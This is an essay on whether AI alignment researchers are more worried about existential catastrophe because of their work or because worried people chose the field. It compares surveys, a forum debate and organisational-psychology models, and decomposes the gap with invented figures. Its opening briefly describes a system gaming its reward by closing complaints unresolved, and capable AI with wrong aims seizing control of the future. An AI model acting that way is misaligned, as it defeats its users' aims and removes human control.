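# Are AI alignment researchers worried because of their work, or did the worried choose the work?

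## The gap in worry and the rival explanations

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. People do it at AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities, and those who do it as their main work make up the field. A company that rewards a customer-service system for closing complaints may get a system that closes them without settling them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) summarised a more general argument of this kind, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for the researchers they surveyed: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The more a system can do, the more harm such a mismatch can cause. Some researchers think that a capable enough system with the wrong aims could permanently take control of the future away from people.

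That would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) that people often use the term for anything that soon locks humanity into a future of almost no value, and a takeover by a superintelligence could qualify even if it killed no one.

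"P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief and can't be calculated from past cases, because there are none. Someone who gives 10% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Two people's numbers are comparable only if both have the same outcome and deadline in mind, so a p(doom) means little without the wording of the question.

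In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked attendees of a small summit for people who work on such risks, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer among 59 respondents was 25%. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, and "AGI" for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do nearly all human jobs.) In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers with recent papers in six leading AI venues how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%.

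The two groups were asked different questions, more than two years apart. The leaders' question covered any cause but only up to 2100, while the researchers' question covered only AI and had no end date. Not all the leaders do alignment research, either. AI safety is broader and covers any work that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI, including policy research, and some people at the summit work on other threats. It is unclear how much of the fivefold difference would remain if both groups were asked the same question. But people in and around the field mostly take its direction for granted and argue about its cause.

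One explanation is that the work makes researchers worried. Someone starts with an ordinary AI researcher's view, spends years on the problem, finds that one proposed solution after another fails, and ends up putting the risk at 25%. The other explanation is that the field attracts people who already held that estimate, since someone who is very worried about AI is more likely to choose alignment as a career than someone who thinks the danger is negligible. This could be true even if nobody learned anything on the job. A survey of the field would give the same median in either case.

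The people who ran the leaders' survey warned that their sample probably leans towards those who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention. A commenter on the results argued that people who worry about the present harms of AI, but don't expect AGI soon, often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. So some of the sorting by worry may happen before anyone applies for a job, when people decide what to call their work.

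### Does thinking longer make people more pessimistic?

People debated the two explanations in August 2025, in the comments under MacAskill's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill had argued that altruists should think more about how good the future will be and less about whether humanity survives, partly because he thought survival was already fairly likely. He cited some forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. Seth Herd, who works on alignment full-time and had earlier done research on motivated reasoning, thought this was far too optimistic. "The more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are," he wrote.

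Herd argued, roughly, that time spent on a task predicts success at it better than anything else does, including raw intelligence. He said the forecasters had spent little time on alignment in particular. People who had spent a lot of time on it were systematically more worried, and their worry increased with the time spent, though the correlation was imperfect. He concluded that outsiders should give these people's opinions much more weight. He said that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, so confidence in a good outcome is unjustified, but he did not say that catastrophe was certain.

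A commenter who writes as Arepo replied with "Citation needed". Arepo's main objection was that it is very hard to know how many people have looked into the arguments for catastrophe and rejected them, because those people have far less incentive to promote their views. For example, a machine-learning researcher might read the case for catastrophe, find a step that looks weak, and return to their usual work without publishing anything about it. Another might find the same case convincing, move into alignment, and write about it for the next ten years. Anyone who later looked for people who have "thought seriously" about AI risk would find the second researcher and miss the first.

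Stefan Schubert similarly argues that, in the AI debate in general, people who expect AI to have smaller effects, good or bad, find the subject less important and take less part, which makes them less visible. The sceptics who do take part may feel out of place. Eryk Salvaggio, in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), likened attending a conference on the threats of AGI to "a church service for someone else's faith".

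When asked for evidence, Herd conceded, "I don't have a nice clean citation. I don't think one exists." He was going by the many individual opinions and surveys he had looked at, and he said he would be shocked, though delighted, to learn that the correlation wasn't there. He also described himself as an optimist who had grown steadily gloomier since making alignment his full-time focus. His case is an example of the first explanation, but it can't show how common such histories are, since people who went the other way have no obvious reason to say so in that thread.

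The two also disagreed about what would count as an informed rejection. Herd thought that optimists rarely engage with the strongest arguments for risk, and that most people who dismiss the danger misunderstand the state of the debate. Arepo called this an argument from Herd's own authority. If the case takes tens of thousands of words to absorb, Arepo argued, an observer has no reason to think that readers who agreed with it understood it better than equally intelligent readers who disagreed. Arepo also put the burden of proof on the pessimists, because their case depends on many premises and fails if one of them is false. This dispute matters for any attempt to settle the question by counting how many serious thinkers hold each view. If agreement with the conclusion becomes the test of having thought seriously, then "serious thinkers are pessimistic" is true by definition, and an outsider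 learns nothing from it.

Arepo and Will Aldred, a professional forecaster, disagreed about what people inside the field believe. Arepo named several organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, that seemed to take practical problems very seriously without putting much credence in extinction. Aldred replied that people he knew at the institute put a good deal of credence in it. Neither cited a survey of its staff.

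Arepo also challenged Herd's premise about time on task, pointing out that every question has specialists who have spent their careers on it, yet superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting events of all kinds) seem to beat them. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, doubted that anybody had established this. Aldred added, quoting his colleague Nuño Sempere, that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions that take decades to resolve, because nobody gets to predict, check and improve. That is a fair objection to relying on forecasters, but it applies to alignment researchers too, because practice helps most when people find out how they did, and nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe.

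"More thought, more pessimism" also combines two claims. The first is that people become more pessimistic when they start thinking about AI risk. Someone who has never considered it has a p(doom) of about zero, so the first few hours of thought can hardly lower it. The second claim, that p(doom) keeps rising even after hundreds of hours of thought, is the one relevant to the gap, because many published AI researchers already know the arguments at least in outline.

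The silence of people who reject the arguments can also produce real changes of mind in others. In a comment under the essay *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, a writer who goes by Raemon recalled holding back from the case for AI risk at first, because it was complicated and a clever argument can convince without being true. Raemon came around over about four years, partly from reading the replies of critics such as the economist Robin Hanson and feeling that they hadn't understood the case. This looks like learning through study, which fits the first explanation. But if Arepo is right that many people who reject the arguments never bother to write, selection had shaped what there was to read, and Raemon was judging the opposition by an incomplete sample.

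### People who leave

Herd had anticipated part of the objection. He granted that people who find AGI intuitively dangerous tend to enter the field, and that they are then as subject to confirmation bias as anyone else. But he argued that if they were wrong, many should move away from that view once they had heard every argument for optimism. He took the field's continued pessimism as a sign that this hadn't happened.

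People who did become less worried might no longer be in the field, and such departures are a third possible source of the gap. Suppose ten people join, five with a p(doom) of 30% and five with 10%, and nobody changes their mind. The average is 20%. If the five at 10% move on to other jobs, the average among those who remain is 30%, and a survey will show a more worried field, although no member has become more worried. People who join worried and then stop worrying also raise the average when they leave, and a survey of those who remain will miss their change of mind, which is the evidence Herd wanted to see. His test is reasonable, but it only works if somebody keeps track of the people who leave.

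Arepo seemed to doubt that people leave in large numbers when their worry fades, and was willing to bet that the same is true in climate change, biological risks and, with slightly less confidence, gerontology. That may be right, since a salary, colleagues and years of specialised skill are good reasons to stay in a job after the original motive has weakened. If so, the less worried would still be there to answer surveys, and departures would explain little of the gap.

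People also leave the field for reasons other than becoming less worried. The essay *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes newcomers who burned out and went back to more conventional careers. A programme manager quoted there suspects that the moral stakes are to blame, because someone who thinks their work helps prevent a catastrophe always has a reason to keep working. If the most worried people are the most likely to burn out, their departures lower the field's average level of worry. So we can't assume that turnover makes the field look more worried than its entrants were.

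The three explanations can all be true at once. A field can attract worried people, make them more worried, and lose those who become less worried, so the question is how large each effect is. Opinion among AI researchers in general may also have shifted over the same years for reasons unrelated to alignment work.

### Why outsiders care

Most people who hear that AI safety leaders put the danger at one in four can't check the reasoning themselves. A legislator or foundation officer has to decide how far to trust that estimate, and wants to know whether researchers reached it through inquiry or had to hold it to join the field. If alignment researchers once thought much as other AI researchers do, and changed their minds because of what they found, the estimate looks like a specialist's finding. If the field admits only people who already hold that view, a survey of its members mostly records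 what they believed before they joined, though some may have investigated the question by then.

The field's history makes the question harder to dismiss. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths along with its problems. Where worried people do much of the hiring, funding and reviewing, a newcomer who isn't worried may have trouble getting in, or may adopt their view without having learned anything new about AI.

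Herd and David Mathers, a superforecaster, argued over this last possibility in the same thread. Part of the field overlaps with the rationalist community, a loose movement that values clear thinking and changing one's mind on evidence. Herd thought this culture makes its members somewhat resistant to bias. Mathers answered that rationalists are also a small group that feels strongly superior to outsiders, that belief in high AI risk seems fairly central to their identity, and that groups like that don't usually weigh such beliefs dispassionately. He allowed that they might be an exception, and that they certainly knew more about AI risk than superforecasters did. His own views had lately been moving towards theirs, though he was still far from expecting catastrophe.

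Nobody in the thread could point to a study that would settle the question. Relevant evidence comes from surveys of people inside and outside the field, researchers' own accounts of how they came to their views, measurements of people's opinions before and after they hear the arguments, and studies of other professions that face the same suspicion.

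## Defining selection and belief change so that they can be measured

Organisational psychologists have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. In 1987 Benjamin Schneider proposed that the people in an organisation become more alike over time. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe his account, known as the attraction-selection-attrition model, as a cycle in which organisations attract people like their members, hire people like their members, and lose those who don't fit. Applied to alignment, the model covers worried people joining and less worried people leaving, but not anyone changing their mind. Psychologists call change after joining "socialisation" and usually treat it as the rival explanation.

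To measure how much each process contributes, we need definitions that don't overlap, and five averages (means) are enough to provide them. Suppose 100 people enter the field in the same year and 60 are still there some years later. All figures here are invented.

| Average p(doom) | Symbol | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 entrants, at entry | E | 22% |
| The 60 who stayed, at entry | S₀ | 25% |
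| The 60 who stayed, now | S₁ | 30% |
| Comparison group, when the cohort entered | C₀ | 10% |
| Comparison group, now | C₁ | 14% |

The comparison group consists of published machine-learning researchers outside the field. Today's gap is S₁ − C₁, or 16 percentage points. Each explanation then becomes a difference between two of the averages:

- Selection at entry is E − C₀, how much more worried the entrants already were. Here it is 12 points.
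- Selective departure is S₀ − E, how much more worried the stayers were at entry than the whole cohort was. Here it is 3 points.
- Belief change is S₁ − S₀, how far the stayers have moved since. Here it is 5 points.
- General drift is C₁ − C₀, how far everybody else has moved. Here it is 4 points.

Drift counts against the gap, because the gap narrows when outsiders become more worried. So:

today's gap = selection at entry + selective departure + belief change − general drift

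S₁ − C₁ = (E − C₀) + (S₀ − E) + (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

16 = 12 + 3 + 5 − 4

On the right-hand side, E, S₀ and C₀ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave S₁ − C₁. The equation therefore holds for any five numbers, so it can't show what caused any of the differences.

The size of the departure term depends on how many people left and how much they differed from the stayers. The 40 leavers must have averaged 17.5% at entry, 7.5 points below the stayers, and 40% of 7.5 points is 3 points. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) derived the same formula to measure how much of an industry's productivity growth came from surviving firms, new firms, and firms that closed. Closures raise the average only if the closing firms were less productive than the survivors while both were operating. Earlier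 methods used a single benchmark for all firms, which in a growing economy credited new firms with economy-wide growth. In Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that such errors amounted to as much as 10 percentage points of growth. Comparing the leavers' 17.5% with the stayers' current 30% would be a similar mistake and would put selective departure at 5 points instead of 3.

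A real field takes in new people every year, so an analyst can do the calculation separately for each year's entrants and then average the results, weighting each year by the number of its entrants still in the field. If the field has grown quickly, most of its members joined recently and have had little time to change their minds, so belief change will tend to look small for that reason alone.

### What goes wrong when a figure is missing

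Suppose a researcher can reach only the 60 of 100 entrants who stayed. She asks what they believed when they joined, and they remember perfectly. Their average was 25%, so she subtracts the comparison group's 10% and estimates selection at entry as 15 points, when it was 12. A colleague has anonymous surveys of all 100 entrants and of today's members, but can't tell who left. He sees the average rise from 22% to 30% and estimates belief change as 8 points, when it was 5. Without data on the leavers, she counts the 3 points of selective departure as selection and he counts them as belief change, but the total is the same.

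Missing data on drift can be just as hard to notice. If nobody surveyed the comparison group when the cohort entered, an analyst might compare the entrants' 22% with the comparison group's 14% today. Selection at entry would then appear to be 8 points, and the total would still be 16 (8 + 3 + 5).

Studying only the field can overstate how much the work changes beliefs. The stayers became 5 points more worried, but ordinary machine-learning researchers became 4 points more worried without doing any alignment research. The work added only 1 point if the stayers would also have moved by 4 points in another job. Economists call this condition the parallel trends assumption. It can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what the stayers would have come to believe elsewhere.

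Even a complete set of five averages leaves out people who changed their minds and then left. Suppose the 40 leavers now average 10%. Then the original 100 average 22% today, the same as at entry, so the cohort as a whole has not become more worried. We could therefore count belief change as zero for the whole cohort and the departure effect as 8 points, the difference between the stayers' 30% and the cohort's 22%. The stayers' average rose by 5 points under either method, but a newcomer who wants to know how the work is likely to affect them needs the figure for everyone who started, including those who left.

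### Where entry falls

A hypothetical student has a p(doom) of 3% when she starts reading about AI risk. After two years of reading she is at 20%, and she takes a paid position in the field. She is now at 22%, while the comparison group has stayed at 10%, so the gap is 12 points. How much of that gap counts as selection and how much as belief change depends on when she is said to have entered the field. If she entered when she started the job, she was 10 points above the comparison group at entry and has risen by 2 since. If she entered when she started reading, she was 7 points below it and has risen by 19. An analyst using the first date can correctly cite her as a worried person who chose the work, and an analyst using the second can correctly cite her as someone who became worried by studying the problem.

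The better starting date depends on the question. To find out whether colleagues and employers change people's views, one would start when people take the job. To find out whether researchers reached their view by looking into the matter, one would start when they first read about AI risk. That earlier date is harder to use because employers have lists of the people they hired, but nobody has a list of everyone who once opened a book about AI risk. Most of those readers would also count as leavers, including anyone who read for an evening and lost interest. The start of a fellowship is a reasonable compromise, because it has a date and a list of names, and many fellows have not yet settled on a career. The analyst should choose the date before seeing the data, since moving it can turn selection into belief change or the reverse.

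In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed police recruits in training, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. They first measured people's values shortly after the transition began. In all three groups, those values already fitted the new setting, which suggests that people had chosen it partly for that reason. But a recruit who came to care more about law and order while preparing to apply would look the same in these data as one who always had.

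Bardi and colleagues found more change after the start among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways. If alignment is similar, a researcher who moves to a new city and makes new friends in the field should change more than one who adds an alignment project to an existing university job.

### Points or odds

The worked example measures everything in percentage points, but odds are also a sensible scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% means odds of 1:4. Someone who moves from 1% to 5%, a rise of 4 points, goes from odds of 1:99 to 1:19, which multiplies the odds by about 5.2. The same factor would take someone from 20% to about 57%, a rise of 37 points.

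Odds are useful because, under the standard rule for revising probabilities, a piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, provided they agree about how strong the evidence is. So these two people could have learned the same thing. Analysts who prefer this scale usually take the logarithm of the odds, which turns equal factors into equal distances, and the identity then holds for average log-odds. But this scale gives a lot of weight to differences between tiny probabilities. A move from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about a hundred, although many people who give either answer may just mean "very unlikely", and an answer of zero has no finite log-odds. Percentage points are the more natural measure for a government that has to weigh the danger against other dangers.

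Measuring change in odds instead of percentage points can reverse a conclusion. For simplicity, this version of the worked example assumes that everyone holds their group's average view. The comparison group rises 4 points, from 10% to 14%, which multiplies its odds by about 1.47. The stayers rise 5 points, from 25% to 30%, which multiplies their odds by only 1.29. If their odds had risen as much as the comparison group's, they would now be at about 33%. So the work made the stayers slightly more worried than they would otherwise have been if change is measured in points, but slightly less worried if it is measured in odds.

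*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows when this problem goes away. Trends are parallel on every scale if group membership is as good as random, or if opinion in each group would have stayed the same over time without the thing under study. The only other case is a mixture, in which some people are as good as randomly divided between the groups and the rest have stable opinions. These conditions don't seem to fit alignment researchers well, since they chose their field while opinion around them was shifting, so an analyst has to choose a scale and justify it.

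Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a partial check. Suppose the share of the comparison group with a p(doom) below 1% falls from 40% to 25%. If only 10% of the entrants started below 1%, the same 15-point fall would leave a share of minus 5%, which is impossible, so the trends can't be parallel on every scale. When they applied this check to American wages between 2007 and 2015, that assumption implied negative employment at wages of around $5 to $7 an hour. Passing the check would not prove that the scale doesn't matter.

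Medians cause a different problem. Surveys often report them because a few very high answers can pull up a mean. If medians replace means, the sum still telescopes, but the terms no longer describe what happened to people. Suppose three researchers enter at 2%, 10% and 30%, and are now at 9%, 10% and 60%. The median is 10% at both dates, but the median change is 7 points. The mean change, about 12 points, equals the change in the mean. The medians of a cohort's stayers and leavers also don't determine the cohort's median. So the safety leaders' 25% and the AI researchers' 5%, which are both medians, would work poorly in the identity even if the two surveys had asked the same question.

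Means also have a weakness, because one person can distort them in a small group. If one of the 60 stayers went from 10% to 90%, the mean would rise by 1.3 points, more than the whole effect of the work in the example. It is safer to publish each person's answers at both dates, without names, so that readers can try more than one measure.

### People who are easier to persuade

Entrants may also differ from other researchers in ways that their p(doom) at entry doesn't measure. Suppose two machine-learning researchers both start at 10%. One is easily persuaded by long arguments, or tends to dwell on what could go wrong, and the other's views are harder to change. The first is more likely to find alignment absorbing and take a job in it. Suppose they do, and five years later they are at 30%. If the field recruits mostly people like this, the identity gives no selection at entry and 20 points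 of belief change. That arithmetic is correct, but the second researcher might have done the same job for five years and still be at 10%.

*But have they engaged with the arguments?* reproduces a passage in which the economist Philip Trammell describes how such a group could form. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How convincing the arguments seem depends partly on their true strength and partly on chance. People who aren't convinced lose interest, and the rest go on to the next round. After a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Trammell argues that if people chosen at random had to hear the whole case, most might remain unpersuaded. If the case has many steps, sceptics will drop out at different ones. Believers will then find that each sceptic has rejected a step that nearly everyone else accepts,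 which makes the sceptics look careless.

People who find the arguments for worry persuasive are more likely to stay in the field. If a study counts people as entering only after they have been persuaded, this filter shows up as selection, since the entrants already believe. The same filter can look like a strong effect of study on belief if people are counted from when they first meet the arguments, especially if nobody follows those who drop out. This kind of selection doesn't show that the field is wrong, because people who are easy to persuade aren't necessarily gullible. If the arguments are good, the people who recognize that will also be the ones who change their minds.

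An interview study suggests that comparing entrants with outsiders who held the same beliefs at the start would not be enough to remove the problem. For *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented arguments for the risk, and wrote to 86 of them five or six months later. Of these, 82 replied, and 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Neither their sympathy for the arguments nor their expectations about when AGI would arrive predicted who would say so. Whether they had reported a change of mind during the interview was a better predictor. The measure is rough, because the follow-up question asked for a yes or no and not for the direction of the change. Still, the result suggests that a study of entrants should record how they react to an argument that is new to them, as well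 as their p(doom).

Temperament raises the same difficulty. Bardi and colleagues cite research in which less agreeable people were more likely to join the military, and became even less agreeable after joining. Service may have caused the later change, but the military may also have attracted people who were already becoming less agreeable. Measuring recruits before and after they join can't separate the two explanations.

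### How Schneider's model has fared

Tests of Schneider's model have given mixed results. The largest early test, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) in *Personality and organizations*, supported it. They compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed by organisation and by industry. Hiring could produce such differences, but so could years of working together. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, pointed out that earlier tests had all used data from a single date, although the model describes a process over time, so they took measurements in several waves. They found that employers' choices contributed most to similarity within organisations, while applicants' preferences contributed most to differences between them.

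The idea that people seek out employers who resemble them has less support. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, showed students videotaped interviews with two kinds of company and had them accept a job at one. Of 14 psychological needs, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one company and those who chose the other. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. Their values seemed to matter at first, but the effect disappeared once he allowed for the kind of work they wanted. They were choosing an occupation, and the particular company hardly mattered. This fits quite well with the suspicion that worried people choose alignment, because alignment is a kind of work. I would expect worry to differ more between alignment researchers and other AI researchers than between the staff of different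 alignment organisations.

Billsberry's review of earlier work is inconclusive on whether misfits leave. In a study of top executives at American banks, those who differed most from their colleagues in background were the most likely to leave, but a study of managers in four British organisations found no sign that misfits had left.

Sometimes change matters more than sorting. In the panel study *Attraction-Selection and Socialization of Work Values*, people's values barely predicted who went to work in public schools, but those who did cared more about pay and job security after they started.

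Most of this research concerns personality and values, which change slowly. A person can revise a probability estimate in an afternoon, so belief change may well play a larger part in alignment than in these studies. Bardi and colleagues similarly expect attitudes to change more easily than values. They cite a study in which engineering students began university with much the same views on punishing criminals as social science and art students, but grew more punitive during their degrees. Someone who surveyed only the final-year students could easily have concluded that engineering attracts punitive people.

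## Comparing worry across groups in surveys

A one-off survey of the field has the same problem as meeting only the final-year engineering students, because it can measure today's gap but not the four terms that make it up. The size of the gap is also uncertain. People in and around the field usually come out about two to five times as worried as other AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question and the kind of average.

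### Estimates from inside the field

The 59 safety leaders disagreed widely, with answers from 5% to 95%. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest leader's answer, 5%, was the median among AI researchers in 2023, so at least half of those researchers gave 5% or less.

All of them were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. In a comment on the results, a critic said the invitations had favoured one cluster of views, centred on effective altruism and two shared offices. The critic guessed that people in this cluster do about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also given attendees memos by some of the cluster's central figures, so the poll results could partly reflect what those figures had written.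 An organiser agreed that the event had selected for a shared outlook, but replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

It isn't obvious which way this biases the median. Another commenter listed groups outside the cluster, including academic machine-learning researchers and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism. More guests from MIRI would probably have raised the median, and more academics lowered it.

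*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, May 2021) reports an older survey that recruited people through their employers. Of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, 44 (38%) responded. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote directly to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and a large funder to pass the survey on. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research, and how likely this was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

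Bensinger's wording covers more than an existential catastrophe, because a future can be very good and still fall far short of what was possible. Comparing those medians with the leaders' 25% therefore doesn't show that the field's worry hardly changed in five years. One respondent answered 50% to the second version and added that their answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading. That difference of roughly 35 points is larger than the difference between many of the groups in these surveys.

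Bensinger's results also surprised him. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to the one in his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did. He thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but that his prediction may also have been wrong from the start. If someone at the centre of the field can overestimate its worry by that much, a survey is a much better measure than impressions from conversation.

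### Estimates from other AI researchers

The figure for AI researchers comes from a much larger sample. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six chosen venues in 2022, offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded. Another edition went out in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said its results were coming soon. They don't seem to have appeared, so the 2023 figures are the latest.

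A 15% response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, but even a modest difference in who responds can shift the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of all the researchers contacted, so the true median would be below 5%. Differences in response of that size do occur. When Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. But academics and industry researchers had the same median estimate of the risk, so this imbalance can't have changed the result much.

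Grace gives a better reason for confidence in a *FAQ* written for AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have filled in a questionnaire because of it. Sceptics may still have stayed away. When AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 edition why they had done so, only twelve replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

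### How the question changes the gap

Grace and colleagues asked about the danger in four ways. They asked everyone about "extremely bad" long-run effects, under the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The table compares the 2023 answers with the leaders' median of 25% and mean of 34%.

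| What the AI researchers estimated | Their median | Their mean | Leaders' median as a multiple | Leaders' mean as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 16% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% | 9% | 5.0 | 3.8 |

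The means are closer together than the medians because a minority of AI researchers give very high answers. The leaders' answers are also skewed, but proportionally less. The median describes a typical member of each group, while the mean gives more weight to the most alarmed people, so neither is the one correct average.

The third row's median is oddly high. It is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though losing control of AI is only one way those advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to picture. The doubling also exaggerates the difference in answers, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and on the question about control, 51% did. That difference of four respondents in a hundred was enough to move the median from 5%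 to 10% and halve the gap.

Medians can hide a real change for the same reason. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. An estimate of general drift therefore depends on whether it uses means or medians. It also depends on the question, because the means on the two extinction questions asked in both years barely moved.

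When the smaller of two numbers is close to zero, a small change in it can change their ratio a lot. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which asked authors from two of the same conferences the "extremely bad" question and got a median of 2%. If 2% is the baseline, the leaders are more than twelve times as worried, but the gap in percentage points grows only from 20 to 23.

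The definition of catastrophe probably matters more than any of this. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters and specialists how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. Those 15 are the group most like the safety leaders, yet their median was about a fifth of the leaders' 25%. They were different people and answered four years earlier, but their question was also narrower, since extinction excludes permanent disempowerment. One leader put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad at all. Another was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war, which the leaders' question also covered.

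A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking them for probabilities. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, found that about 3% named existential risk. It ranked sixteenth, far behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Another category, alignment and control, accounted for 4% of answers, some of which may overlap with those naming existential risk. The response rate may have been only 4%, the figure AI Impacts gives for a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that appears to be the same one.

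Karanam treats the 3% as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it probably does correct them about what occupies AI researchers. But it doesn't conflict with a median p(doom) of 5%. A researcher can think AI has a one in twenty chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Alignment researchers would probably answer the same question very differently from other AI researchers, because many of them chose their job to work on what worries them most. The question measures people's priorities, which are even more closely tied to career choice than their probability estimates are.

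### Asking both groups the same questions

Most of these comparisons are between separate surveys, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave safety researchers, academics and industry staff the same questionnaire. Of the 1,090 people contacted, 111 (about 10%) replied. Although the title mentions P(doom), the published comparison uses agreement with statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than probabilities. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and the industry staff 3.57. On the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", the averages were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71, in the same order.

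These differences are large, and different wording can't explain them. But the safety group was tiny. All nine of its published averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. In a group that size, one person switching from strong disagreement to strong agreement would have moved the average by 0.57 points. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The survey is good evidence that the two groups differ in the expected direction, but weak evidence of the size of the difference.

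The groups agreed on more than the averages above suggest. When asked whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, academics averaged 3.95 and industry staff 3.71, both close to "agree". So an AI researcher may have a low p(doom) or think people overstate the risk, and still want colleagues to take it seriously.

### AI researchers chose their work too

Someone who thinks AI may well end in catastrophe has a good reason not to spend a career making it more capable. Such a person may never enter machine learning, or may leave it for alignment, so machine-learning researchers may not be a neutral baseline, even though they know the technology.

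Suppose 100 machine-learning researchers have an average p(doom) of 10%, and ten of them are at 40%. If those ten move into alignment, the 90 who remain average about 6.7%, and the gap between the groups is 33 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

This is an unusual form of selection at entry. Part of the gap could come from calm people staying in machine learning, which people may overlook when they hear that the field selects for worry. This selection would also distort the estimate of general drift. Anyone who surveyed the machine-learning researchers before and after the ten left would see their average fall from 10% to 6.7%, and might conclude that people outside the field had become less worried.

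It is unclear how strong this effect is. Academics and industry researchers in the 2023 survey both had a median of 5%. That is some evidence against a strong effect, because if worried people avoid building AI, they might be rarest in industry, where companies build the most capable systems. But academics improve AI systems too, and some worried people join AI companies hoping to make the technology safer.

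Grace and colleagues drew their sample from conferences where safety researchers also publish, so the comparison group includes some safety researchers. There can't be many, because only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and anyone who works on AI safety would presumably be among them. Even if everyone in that 10% had given a high number, removing them would leave the median at 5%, because that is also the answer now at the 45th percentile.

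Superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, which may make them a better baseline, but worry can also influence who stays in the group. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will probably end in catastrophe may lose interest in predicting elections and go to work on AI safety. The next survey would then count that person among the safety researchers, and the forecasters as a group would look calmer. It is hard to find a group of people who know a lot about AI and whose worry didn't influence whether they joined or stayed.

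### Does worry rise with exposure?

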